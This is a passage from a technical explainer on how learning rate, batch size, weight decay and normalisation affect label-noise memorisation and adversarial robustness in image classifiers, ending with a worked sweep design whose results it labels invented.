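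(γ/σ)² × (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

times as much as in a network without the layer. With γ/σ = 2, t = 5 and B = 256, that is about 3.2 times. The formula assumes that the example has little in common with the rest of the batch, which the network already classifies correctly.

Penalising γ/σ cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to almost zero in some runs, while accuracy on correctly labelled examples stayed near 100%. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than removing the layers, which also reduced test accuracy somewhat.

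Other normalisation methods also increased memorisation in the paper's tests. With 5% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer scored 99.9% with layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately, and 21.2% without it. But transformers are hard to train without normalisation, so the second network may have learned little.

### Weight decay and the timing of generalisation

Weight decay can also change how soon a network learns a rule. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a table of alignment scores for two five-letter strings. An answer counted as correct only if all 36 entries were right. The models reached 98% validation accuracy in the fewest steps with an intermediate amount of training data, and needed more steps with larger datasets.

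A repeat of the test used AdamW with weight decay λ set to 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The dataset size at which training was fastest changed with λ. Without weight decay, fewer runs reached the high-accuracy threshold, especially on small datasets. The average times leave out runs that never reached it, so they make training without weight decay look faster than it was.

So and colleagues also devised a useful memorisation test for models that generate text or tables. They added four random bits to each training answer, and the model could learn these bits only by memorising them. On larger datasets, it learned the 36-entry table before it memorised the bits. The experiment shows that weight decay affects when the model generalises, but they didn't run the memorisation test at different values of λ, so it doesn't show whether weight decay reduces memorisation.

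### Sweeping weight decay

A sweep needs known wrong labels and runs long enough for weight decay to act:

1. Fix the batch size, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and inject wrong labels into the training data.
2. Train with λ = 0 and with several values about a factor of three apart.
3. At each checkpoint, turn dropout off and record validation accuracy, A, M and R, along with the total length of the weight vector.
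4. Test more closely spaced values around the best one, since the useful range may be narrow.
5. Repeat the best run at half the learning rate, once with the same λ and once with twice the λ. If the second run is closer to the original, the product η·λ matters more than λ alone.

Training for 100 epochs on 50,000 images with a batch size of 128 takes about 39,100 steps. With SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.1, weight decay alone would leave 68% of a weight's initial value at λ = 0.0001, 31% at 0.0003 and 2% at 0.001. Values far below 0.0001 would barely shrink the weights in that time. λ has to be tuned again after switching to Adam or AdamW.

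| A (correct labels fitted) | M (wrong labels fitted) | Validation accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Below its earlier peak | Too little decay |
| High | High | Still at its peak | Decay isn't preventing memorisation, but accuracy hasn't suffered |
| High | Near chance | At its peak | A good range |
| High except on rare classes | Near chance | Slightly lower | Decay is removing rare but correct examples |
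| Low | Near chance | Low | Too much decay, or another setting is preventing learning |

Too much weight decay can take a long time to cause visible harm. The arithmetic network at λ = 20 reached 100% accuracy on new sums before it collapsed, so a checkpoint from mid-training would have been excellent. A steady fall in the length of the weight vector after accuracy levels off is an early warning. In layers followed by normalisation, however, the output depends only on the direction of the weights, so a falling length doesn't by itself mean that the network is losing the pattern.

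## How the same settings change robustness to small input changes

If memorised labels make a network brittle, settings that prevent memorisation should also make it more robust. Nakkiran's artificial images of squares show that this can happen, and theory and experiments on MNIST and CIFAR provide further evidence. But the settings also affect brittleness in other ways, and the same change can make a network more robust to one attack and less robust to another.

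### Why one wrong label endangers the inputs around it

Suppose a network has learned to answer "dog" for a training image of a cat. Any new cat image close enough to that one is vulnerable, because a small change can turn it into the mislabelled image. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* turns this observation into a theorem. In a simple case, the data form k equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If the training set has at least

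(k/η) × ln(k/p)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − p, a change of at most 2ρ can fool any classifier that fits every training label, on every input in the clusters.

With 100 clusters and 10% wrong labels, about 7,600 training examples are enough to keep the chance that some cluster has no mislabelled example to about p = 5%. Each cluster then contains about 76 examples, of which seven or eight have wrong labels, and the chance that a given cluster has none is about 1 in 2,000. A classifier that is wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples would have perfect test accuracy, but a small change could move any input to one of those positions.

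Photographs may not form such tidy clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version that works without them. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the training set has at least

(8N / (μ·η)) × ln(2N/p)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − p, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error rate of at least μ/4 under changes of up to ρ. With 100 balls covering all the data, and η and p as before, about 66,000 examples guarantee an error rate of 25%.

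For images, N is so large that Paleka and Sanyal estimate the theorem would need more than 10^784 examples to explain the vulnerability that networks already show after training on 50,000 MNIST images. They also show that no theorem this general could need far fewer, by constructing data whose points lie so far apart that a classifier can fit all the wrong labels and stay robust almost everywhere. Real networks must therefore be vulnerable over a larger region than fitting the wrong labels requires. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network changes its output over a wide area around a mislabelled example, especially in directions where real images don't vary.

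In other theoretical work, the effect of overfitting on robustness depends on the model and the training method. According to *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), fitting noise can make the error under attack grow very large even when the true function is robust and ordinary error stays low. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises proofs that adversarially trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks can overfit and still come close to the lowest possible robust error, provided the allowed input changes are moderate.

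### Experiments with wrong labels

*How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* tests whether fitting wrong labels makes a network less robust, using a dataset made from just two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples is one of the two images plus random pixel noise, and some of the labels are flipped. When the pixel noise was weak, the network couldn't distinguish the copies of each image, so it failed to fit the wrong labels and stayed robust. When the pixel noise was strong, the network fitted every label. In that case, as more labels were flipped, test error stayed close to zero while error under a PGD attack rose sharply.

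In the network's last internal layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the theorem would suggest. The attack found far fewer adversarial examples at iteration 20, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than at iteration 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack again rose much faster than ordinary test error as the researchers added wrong labels.

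Mistakes by human annotators seem to reduce robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks until they fitted human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 9% and 40% of which were wrong. Networks trained on labels with the same share of random errors were more vulnerable to PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

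This is probably because people tend to mislabel unusual images. In CIFAR-10, the images that annotators got wrong had above-average memorisation scores, which suggests that the dataset contains few similar images. A wrong label on such an image makes few new inputs vulnerable to small changes. Random errors also fall on images with many similar neighbours, where they affect more inputs. The noise-injection test uses random errors, so it probably overstates how much robustness a network loses to the natural errors in its data. A matching run without the injected labels gives a better measure of robustness.

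Correct labels don't guarantee robustness either. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* compares two networks on the broad classes of CIFAR-100. One learned the broad classes directly, while the other learned the detailed classes within them and added up its outputs for each broad class. The network trained on detailed labels was more robust at every attack strength tested, so robustness depends on which features a network learns from its labels as well as on whether the labels are correct.

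### Two attacks that give opposite answers

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size of networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10. They measured robustness in two ways, both using 1,000 test images and input changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

In the transfer test, the attacker alters images to fool ten surrogates, which are networks of various designs trained with default settings, and then tries those images on the target network. In the query test, the attacker runs up to 500 altered versions of an image through the target and uses its output scores, rather than surrogates, to guide the search. In both tests, robust accuracy is the share of images for which the attack fails to change the prediction.

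The table gives results for a single ResNet18 and for the averaged outputs of three ResNet18s, each trained on a separate third of the data.

| Learning rate | Single: ordinary accuracy | Single: transfer test | Single: query test | Three: ordinary accuracy | Three: transfer test | Three: query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
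| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

Zimmer and Karame report that a lower learning rate improves robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%, and that a higher one improves robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. These figures are percentage points, and both come from the group of three, where robustness rose from 2% to 66% against transferred attacks and from 20% to 48% against query-based attacks. For a single network, the largest gains across all the rates tested were 49 and 16 points, respectively.

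Lowering the learning rate improved results on the transfer test but hurt ordinary accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduced the single network's ordinary accuracy by 12 points. On ImageNet, going from 0.1 to 0.001 raised transfer robustness only from 11% to 20%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

Weaker weight decay and larger batches also helped on the transfer test. Cutting weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised a single network's score from 0% to 41%, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised the score to 27%. The effects on the query test are harder to judge because a single network's score at the default settings, which appear in all four sweeps, ranges from 26% to 34%. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 2,048 lowered the query score from 36% to 28%, a drop no larger than that range.

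### The smoothness explanation

Zimmer and Karame explain both trends by smoothness, meaning how slowly the slope of the loss changes as the pixels change. A high learning rate rules out solutions where the loss has high curvature with respect to the weights, and they argue that this also lowers its curvature with respect to the inputs. Networks trained at lower rates had higher input curvature in their measurements, which supports this argument.

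For the query test, they use an earlier result on the smallest change that can fool a network. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the prediction, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and σ the largest curvature. The change must have a length of at least

c/|g| − 2σ·c²/|g|³.

With c = 1 and |g| = 10, this minimum is 0.08 if σ is 10 and 0.04 if σ is 30, so smoother networks should withstand larger input changes.

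The paper's explanation for the transfer result is that a less smooth target has gradients that point in different directions from the surrogates' gradients, so an input change made to fool the surrogates is less likely to fool the target. The typical cosine similarity between the gradients was about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to zero at low ones. This measurement supports the explanation better than the paper's theorem does. The theorem sets an upper limit on transfer that rises with the target's curvature if nothing else changes, so only the lower similarity can reduce it.

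The choice of surrogates may also explain part of the effect. They were all trained at the default learning rate of 0.1, so a target trained at 0.0001 differs from them in its settings as well as its starting weights. Attacks built on surrogates trained at 0.0001 might fool it more often. Zimmer and Karame did not report that comparison, which would show whether a low learning rate makes a network hard to fool or just different from the surrogates.

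### Why a single robustness score is not a diagnosis

The network trained at 0.0001 is far more robust than the one trained at 0.1 in the transfer test, but less robust in the query test. Neither is robust in a strong sense, because Nakkiran's PGD attack, which uses the target's own gradients, fooled an ordinarily trained ResNet18 on 99.6% of images with the same limit.

A high score on the transfer test is also ambiguous. It could mean that the network relies less on fragile features that other networks share, or that it still relies on them but has an irregular loss surface that makes attacks built on other networks less effective. Memorised wrong labels might produce such a surface. If so, memorisation would improve the transfer score while making the network easier to fool with attacks built on it directly. Zimmer and Karame did not count memorised labels or run the relabel-and-retrain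 test, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Settings in adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces brittleness much more than ordinary tuning does, but it is also sensitive to the settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier studies had used weight decay of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 without treating the choice as important. On CIFAR-10, with input changes limited to 8/255, a WideResNet's robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 49.5% with weight decay of 0.0001 and 56.6% with 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 85.9% to 86.1%.

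Weaker decay let the network learn faster at first, but robust overfitting also began sooner. This earlier overfitting only partly explains why a decay of 0.0005 did best, because it remained the best of the three values when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate early enough to avoid the overfitting. The finding that weaker decay helps on the transfer test comes from a different training method and attack, so the two results don't conflict.

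Batch size mattered mainly when the learning rate stayed fixed. The table gives robust accuracy for the same WideResNet.

| Batch size | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate scaled with batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 256 | 52.9% | 56.1% |
| 512 | 50.2% | 55.5% |

Keeping the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) constant recovered most of the robustness lost at large batch sizes. At a fixed learning rate, ordinary accuracy was slightly higher with a batch size of 512 than with 128, so choosing between them by ordinary accuracy would have given a less robust network. With a ResNet18, SGD with momentum reached 53.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.9% for Adam and 46.6% for AdamW, but Pang and colleagues list only one initial learning rate for the two adaptive optimisers.

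### Does adversarial training ignore wrong labels?

A network that predicts the same class throughout a neighbourhood of each image should be less able to fit a wrong label when correctly labelled images are nearby. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* tests this on MNIST with random labels for 15% of the training set. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

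The network was therefore very selective about which labels it left unfitted, but it still fitted most of the wrong ones. Assigning random labels to 15% of 60,000 images produces about 8,100 wrong labels, and the network left only about an eighth of these unfitted.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, found that the answer depends on the loss function. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Standard adversarial training, which computes the loss only on attacked images, failed to converge, and changing the network design, optimiser, number of attack steps or perturbation limit didn't help. But TRADES, another form of adversarial training, fitted almost all the random labels, even under attack. Its loss is

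loss on the original image + β × difference between the predictions for the original and attacked images.

Under TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the network could memorise the original images first and later learn to give the same answers for slightly altered versions. Standard adversarial training uses attacked images from the start, which is harder, and its gradients change abruptly from step to step. When Dong and colleagues began with the loss on original images and gradually moved to attacked ones, standard training fitted the random labels too. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation made little difference to memorisation under TRADES.

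They also argue that correct labels can act like noise in adversarial training. Some images lie so close to another class that a network shouldn't be certain about every altered version, but training on the label pushes it to be. In their view, memorising these labels causes robust overfitting, which did not occur when the perturbation limit was small. With an added penalty for departing from a running average of past predictions, much like early-learning regularisation, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.0 points after the best checkpoint instead of 5.9.

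Adversarial training resists fitting wrong labels, but it also leaves some rare, correctly labelled images unfitted, which helps explain why it lowers ordinary accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes evidence that fitting harmless unusual examples improves ordinary accuracy and has little effect on robustness, whereas memorising mislabelled examples reduces robustness.

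### Robustness to shortcuts

Large learning rates can also make a network robust to shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues use "robust" only in this sense, which is separate from robustness to small pixel changes. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits. The label is the dimmer digit on the left, but the brighter digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of the training images. A network that reads only the right-hand digit could withstand any change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still give the wrong label whenever the digits differ.

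Barsbey and colleagues compared the learning rate with batch size, momentum, weight penalties, a loss that emphasises difficult examples and a form of sharpness-aware minimisation. A high learning rate matched or beat each of these at producing networks that were accurate without the shortcut, used the intended features and still worked after pruning (removing some of their neurons). A high rate with a weight penalty sometimes did better still. On ordinary CIFAR images, networks trained at high rates relied more on the outlines of objects and less on backgrounds, colours and textures than those trained at low rates.

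The better query scores at high learning rates do not establish robustness to small input changes. A network can rely on outlines rather than textures and still detect those outlines through fragile pixel patterns, and Barsbey and colleagues did not report adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training increased reliance on shortcuts, which is another reason to test for the two kinds of robustness separately.

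### Choosing when the goals conflict

Correcting wrong labels is the best first step where practical, because it removes a source of both memorisation and brittleness without requiring a compromise on settings. After that, the choice of settings depends on which failures matter.

| Main concern | Where to start | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A high initial rate, stopping before memorisation grows | M, corrected for chance |
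| Shortcuts | A high rate, perhaps with stronger weight decay | Accuracy where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Small input changes | Adversarial training with tuned weight decay and early stopping | Accuracy under a strong attack that uses the network's own gradients |

A high initial learning rate helps image classifiers avoid both memorising wrong labels and relying on shortcuts, and it makes them more robust to attacks built by querying the model. The exception is robustness to attacks transferred from a surrogate model, which improves with a lower rate. A very low rate is still a poor way to improve it, because ordinary accuracy falls and the gain may disappear if the surrogate is trained at the same rate.

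Tuning ordinary training isn't enough when robustness to small changes is a firm requirement. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for each type of system. Their best single network had 87% ordinary accuracy, 51% on the transfer test and 30% on the query test, compared with 86%, 69% and 68% for an adversarially trained network. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend SGD with momentum, a batch size of 128 and weight decay of 0.0005. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on rare classes and on images without the shortcut, so both are worth checking afterwards.

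If adversarial training takes too much compute, searching over the settings jointly can still find a better compromise than tuning one at a time. The best single network in Zimmer and Karame's search had a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, but a batch size of 1,024 and weight decay of only 0.00002. Its ratio η/B was about a sixth of the default and its product η·λ about an eighteenth, so it may have behaved like a low-rate run in both respects. The search selected for ordinary accuracy and the lower of the two attack scores. With noisy labels or a known shortcut in the data, it would also need to include M or accuracy without the shortcut. Otherwise it could select a network that does well under both attacks but has memorised the noise.

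## Diagnosing a training run: a worked example

One network can both memorise noise and rely on predictive but fragile patterns, so a diagnosis needs a score for each.

The memorisation score is κ, the share of injected wrong labels that the network predicts, corrected for chance. The relabel score is how accurately a fresh network classifies ordinary test images after training on the first network's relabelled attacks. The attacks should use the fixed shift, because robust features can leak into the random-target version. On CIFAR-10, a fixed-shift score near or below 10% is low. Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7% with an ordinary network.

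| κ | Relabel score | What this suggests | Check that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The network uses predictive but fragile patterns and has memorised little noise | Train for longer at a lower rate, in case memorisation has only been delayed |
| High | Low | The network has memorised noise, which may explain its brittleness | Repeat the relabel test with a stronger attack and a better-tuned fresh network |
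| High | High | The network does both, and either could make it brittle | Train a matching network on correct labels. If it is just as brittle, memorised noise isn't the main cause |
| Low | Low | The network does little of either | Check its accuracy on correctly labelled images, since it may have learned little of anything |

Both scores can be high because memorising 10% of the labels doesn't stop a network from learning predictive patterns from the other 90%.

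A low relabel score is the easiest result to misread. Engstrom and colleagues warn that even very rigorous researchers can accidentally use a weak attack. The tester should therefore report how often the attack makes the network predict the target class, and check whether more attack steps raise that share. If the fresh network fits neither the correct labels nor the shifted ones on new images, it has trained badly, and its score can't be used to judge the original network. As a control, the tester can run the whole procedure on an ordinary network already known to give a high score.

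### Designing the 24 runs

Suppose an engineer wants to know how three settings affect both scores for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The engineer holds out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and gives 4,500 of the rest wrong labels, which leaves 40,500 with correct labels. The engineer then trains the network using SGD with momentum, with every combination of two initial learning rates (0.1 and 0.025), two batch sizes (128 and 512) and two weight decays (0.0005 and 0.0001). Running each of the eight combinations with three random seeds gives 24 runs.

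Everything else stays fixed, including the network, momentum, data augmentation and number of epochs. Each run trains for 100 epochs at its initial learning rate, then 50 at a tenth of it. The batch normalisation layers should compute their averages over groups of 128 images at both batch sizes. For the relabel test, the engineer attacks only the correctly labelled images, so that memorised labels don't affect the result. The settings for the attack and the fresh network stay the same throughout.

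The learning rate η and the batch size B both change by a factor of four, so we can separate the effect of η from the effect of the ratio η/B.

| η | B | η/B | η × steps per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 0.00078 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 512 | 0.00020 | 9 |
| 0.025 | 128 | 0.00020 | 9 |
| 0.025 | 512 | 0.00005 | 2 |

The two middle rows have the same ratio, and the weights can move the same distance per epoch in both. They should give the same results if only the ratio matters, but different results if the learning rate itself matters, for example because it limits how steep a solution can be.

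Each seed should change the starting weights, the order of the images, the augmentation, the validation split and the choice of wrong labels. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured these sources of variation on five tasks. Different starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as different samples of the data. Averaging any number of runs that differed only in their starting weights was at most about as good as averaging two fully independent runs. Using the same three seeds for all eight combinations lets the engineer compare runs in pairs that share their data and wrong labels.

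### How large a difference has to be

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 percentage points after 4 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of

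0.15 × √(2/3) = 0.12 points,

so a gap smaller than about 0.25 could easily be chance.

Most of this spread came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan divided the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of 64-epoch runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average, so choosing the best of three seeds gains almost nothing. But as Jordan raised the learning rate, real differences between runs appeared at the rate where average accuracy began to fall. A wide spread between seeds may therefore mean that the learning rate is too high.

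Jordan's figures are for clean labels, so the engineer should also estimate the spread from the sweep itself. Eight combinations with three seeds each give 16 degrees of freedom, enough for a usable estimate.

The full grid gives more precision than separate pairs of runs. To estimate the effect of the learning rate, the engineer compares the 12 runs at 0.1 with the 12 at 0.025, which reduces the standard error from 0.12 to 0.06. The engineer uses the same 24 runs to estimate the effects of batch size and weight decay.

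As another check, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting how often one setting beats another in paired runs. They ask for a win rate of at least 75%, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. In their simulations with 50 data splits, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. Three pairs are too few, since one setting would win all three by luck an eighth of the time. The grid provides 12 pairs for each setting.

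### Matching runs by training loss

In each epoch, the weights in the slowest combination can travel only a sixteenth as far as those in the fastest, so the engineer also compares runs at equal loss:

1. After every epoch, calculate the average loss on the 40,500 correctly labelled images, without augmentation and with the weights fixed.
2. Choose a loss that every run reaches before its learning rate falls, such as 0.3.
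3. Find the two checkpoints on either side of that loss and interpolate κ between them.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová similarly plot test error against error on randomly labelled images, with no time axis. Their graphs show how much test accuracy each network has lost by the time it reaches a given level of memorisation.

Two runs with the same loss may still differ in accuracy, because weight decay makes a network less confident. A second comparison at equal accuracy on the correct labels is therefore useful. So is a comparison at the end of training, because people often use the final network and some settings have their main effect late in training.

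### Reading the results

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over three seeds, and the equal-loss column gives κ at a loss of 0.3.

| Setting | η | B | λ | Test accuracy | κ at end | κ at equal loss | Relabel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 128 | 0.0005 | 92.6% | 22% | 3% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 128 | 0.0001 | 92.4% | 71% | 5% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 512 | 0.0005 | 91.5% | 48% | 6% | 40% |
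| 4 | 0.1 | 512 | 0.0001 | 90.9% | 83% | 9% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 128 | 0.0005 | 91.4% | 50% | 7% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.025 | 128 | 0.0001 | 91.0% | 85% | 8% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.025 | 512 | 0.0005 | 89.8% | 78% | 11% | 18% |
| 8 | 0.025 | 512 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 91% | 12% | 41% |

Settings 1 and 2 are effectively tied on test accuracy, but setting 2 has memorised 71% of the wrong labels and setting 1 only 22%. Training accuracy would have revealed the problem. If setting 2 fits 99.5% of the correct labels, its training accuracy is

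0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 71% = 96.7%,

well above the 90% that a network could reach without matching any wrong labels.

Setting 7 seems to rely much less on non-robust features than the others. Suppose the engineer checks the attack and finds that it produced the target class on 52% of images for setting 7 and on at least 98% for the rest. With more attack steps, the share for setting 7 rises to 98% and its relabel score to 40%, so the low score came from a weak attack. The engineer repeats the longer attack on all eight settings to keep the comparison fair and finds no setting that clearly changes the relabel score.

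Raising the learning rate from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers the average final κ from 76% to 56%. But settings 3 and 5, which share a ratio η/B and a weight decay, have κ values of 48% and 50%, and settings 4 and 6 have 83% and 85%. If κ varies by 3 points between seeds, the average difference of 2 points has a standard error of 1.7, so it could be due to chance. The ratio η/B therefore explains the results better than the learning rate alone.

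These pairs also match in how far the weights can travel, so they can't show whether gradient noise or distance is responsible. In the equal-loss column, which compares runs at the same loss on the correct labels, κ averages 9.5% at the lower learning rate and 5.75% at the higher one, so the difference doesn't come simply from how well each run has fitted them.

Stronger weight decay, by contrast, lowers κ by only 1.75 points at equal loss but by 33 points at the end of training. Most of its benefit comes late, so an engineer who looked only at the equal-loss results would have dismissed weight decay.

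### Estimating an interaction

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. To estimate the interaction between learning rate and weight decay, the engineer calculates how much stronger decay lowers κ at each rate, averaging over batch sizes:

- at η = 0.1: 77 − 35 = 42 points
- at η = 0.025: 88 − 64 = 24 points

The interaction is the difference, 18 points. Each of the four averages covers six runs, so with a standard deviation of 3 points the standard error is

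3 × √(4/6) = 2.4 points.

That is twice the standard error for the effect of a single setting, so a sweep can detect a setting's own effect but miss an interaction of the same size. *DECoVaC* (2019) recommends fitting a linear mixed model to results from many settings and seeds. The model can estimate all the effects together while accounting for shifts shared by runs with the same seed.

Part of these 18 points may be an artefact, because κ can't exceed 100% and the runs at the low rate are already close to that. A common remedy is to repeat the calculation with the log-odds, ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which have no upper limit. Stronger decay lowers the log-odds by 1.91 at the high rate and 1.39 at the low one. The effect is now 38% larger at the high rate, down from 75%, so the interaction is weaker but still present.

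In these invented results, setting 1 is the best choice for avoiding memorised noise. It lies at the edge of the grid, so the next runs should try a higher ratio η/B and stronger weight decay. The results give no reason to expect that these settings will reduce reliance on non-robust features, so an engineer who needs robustness to small input changes should test adversarial training.

The relabel test uses most of the compute. Training the original 24 networks takes 3,600 epochs. For each network, the test attacks 40,500 images for 100 steps, which takes about as much compute as 90 epochs, and trains a fresh network, which takes about 135 more. Testing all 24 networks adds 5,400 epochs. Testing one seed per setting first would cut that to 1,800.

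### A sweep on the squares data

Nakkiran published only one group of training settings for the black and white squares, and a search for reruns with other learning rates or weight decays found none. The closest published experiment is the one with noisy copies of two MNIST digits in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*

A sweep could use the same 10,000 images and ResNet18 with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Over the roughly 1,580 steps of Nakkiran's run, AdamW's weight decay would shrink the weights by only 0.016% at a learning rate η of 0.00001 and λ = 0.01. Training for 200 epochs, with λ chosen so that η·λ is 0, 0.00001 or 0.0001, would give decay more effect. Decay alone would then leave 100%, 85% or 21% of a weight's initial value. With three seeds, this makes 27 runs, which take about as much compute as 1,080 epochs on CIFAR-10.

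Early stopping requires no extra runs, only saved checkpoints, including several from the first epoch. At each checkpoint, the experimenter records M (the share of wrong labels the network matches) and the smallest change per pixel that flips the prediction on a typical test image.

| Proposed explanation | Prediction for the squares | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels cause the brittleness | The network stays robust at any setting while M is near zero | A change of 0.01 fools a network with M near zero |
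| Large steps rule out steep solutions | M stays low at a high enough rate and climbs after the rate falls | M climbs just as fast at the highest stable rate |
| Weight decay makes memorisation costly | Some strength of decay lowers M while the network still tells black from white | M reaches 100% at every strength that allows learning |
| Predictive but fragile patterns cause the brittleness | The data contain none, so the relabel score stays near zero | The relabel score is well above 50% |
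| Overlapping features cause the brittleness | At equal M, a wider network withstands larger changes | Width makes no difference |

The last prediction is an inference from Gorton and Lewis's account. A wider network has more room to store the details that identify each mislabelled image, so those details should interfere less. Testing the prediction would require extra runs with a wider ResNet.

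Because white images differ by at most 0.2 per pixel, memorising a single wrong label on one of them cuts the tolerance of all the others from almost 0.9 to 0.2 or less. The training settings can only affect how far below 0.2 the tolerance falls.

### Mistakes that can reverse a conclusion

| Mistake | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Comparing runs only at equal epochs | The run with less memorisation also has a higher loss on correctly labelled images |
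| Measuring M on augmented images | M rises in a separate pass over the original images |
| Changing the batch size without considering η/B | Runs with the same ratio agree even though their learning rates differ |
| Choosing the best seed by test accuracy | Its advantage disappears on new test images |
| Varying only the starting weights | The result changes with a new validation split or a new choice of wrong labels |
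| Using a weak attack | The attack often misses the target class, or more steps make it succeed more often |
| Training the fresh network badly | It scores poorly on both the correct and the shifted labels |
| Using only random targets in the relabel test | The score drops to about 10% or lower with the fixed shift |

Testing many effects at once can also mislead. Three settings produce seven effects: one for each setting, one for each pair and one for all three together. With four measurements, that makes 28 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. The engineer should also name the main comparison before training starts.

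### A cheaper version for large models

When retraining costs too much, an engineer can still examine the finished network, but must first find some wrong labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, checking 500 random training examples by hand would find only about 15 errors, and a memorisation rate based on 15 examples has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. A more efficient approach is to flag suspicious examples with a method such as Li and colleagues' gradient patterns, have people check a few hundred, and count how many confirmed errors the network still reproduces. This estimates the memorisation rate among flagged errors, which may differ from the rate among all wrong labels.

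The relabel test needs the large network only to generate the attacks. A ten-step attack on 10,000 images may be enough, and a much smaller new network can be trained on the attacked images. A high score is still informative, but a low one may mean only that the small network can't learn the same patterns.

Testing whether attacks transfer to a public network takes even less work. But low transfer does not prove that a network avoids non-robust features, because Zimmer and Karame found that a low learning rate can also reduce transfer.

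These measurements are more useful with checkpoints saved before and after a learning-rate cut, because the engineer can see which scores changed. To study the effects of the settings, the engineer can run the 24-run design on a smaller network of the same type, then fine-tune copies of the large network at two learning rates on data with deliberately wrong labels added. The fine-tuning results apply only to fine-tuning, since the original training settings may have different effects.

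With a single finished network, the only source of variation is the test data. Bouthillier and colleagues note that their method for comparing training procedures doesn't apply in this case. Testing on more images can measure that network's brittleness more precisely, but it can't show whether another run with the same settings would turn out the same way.
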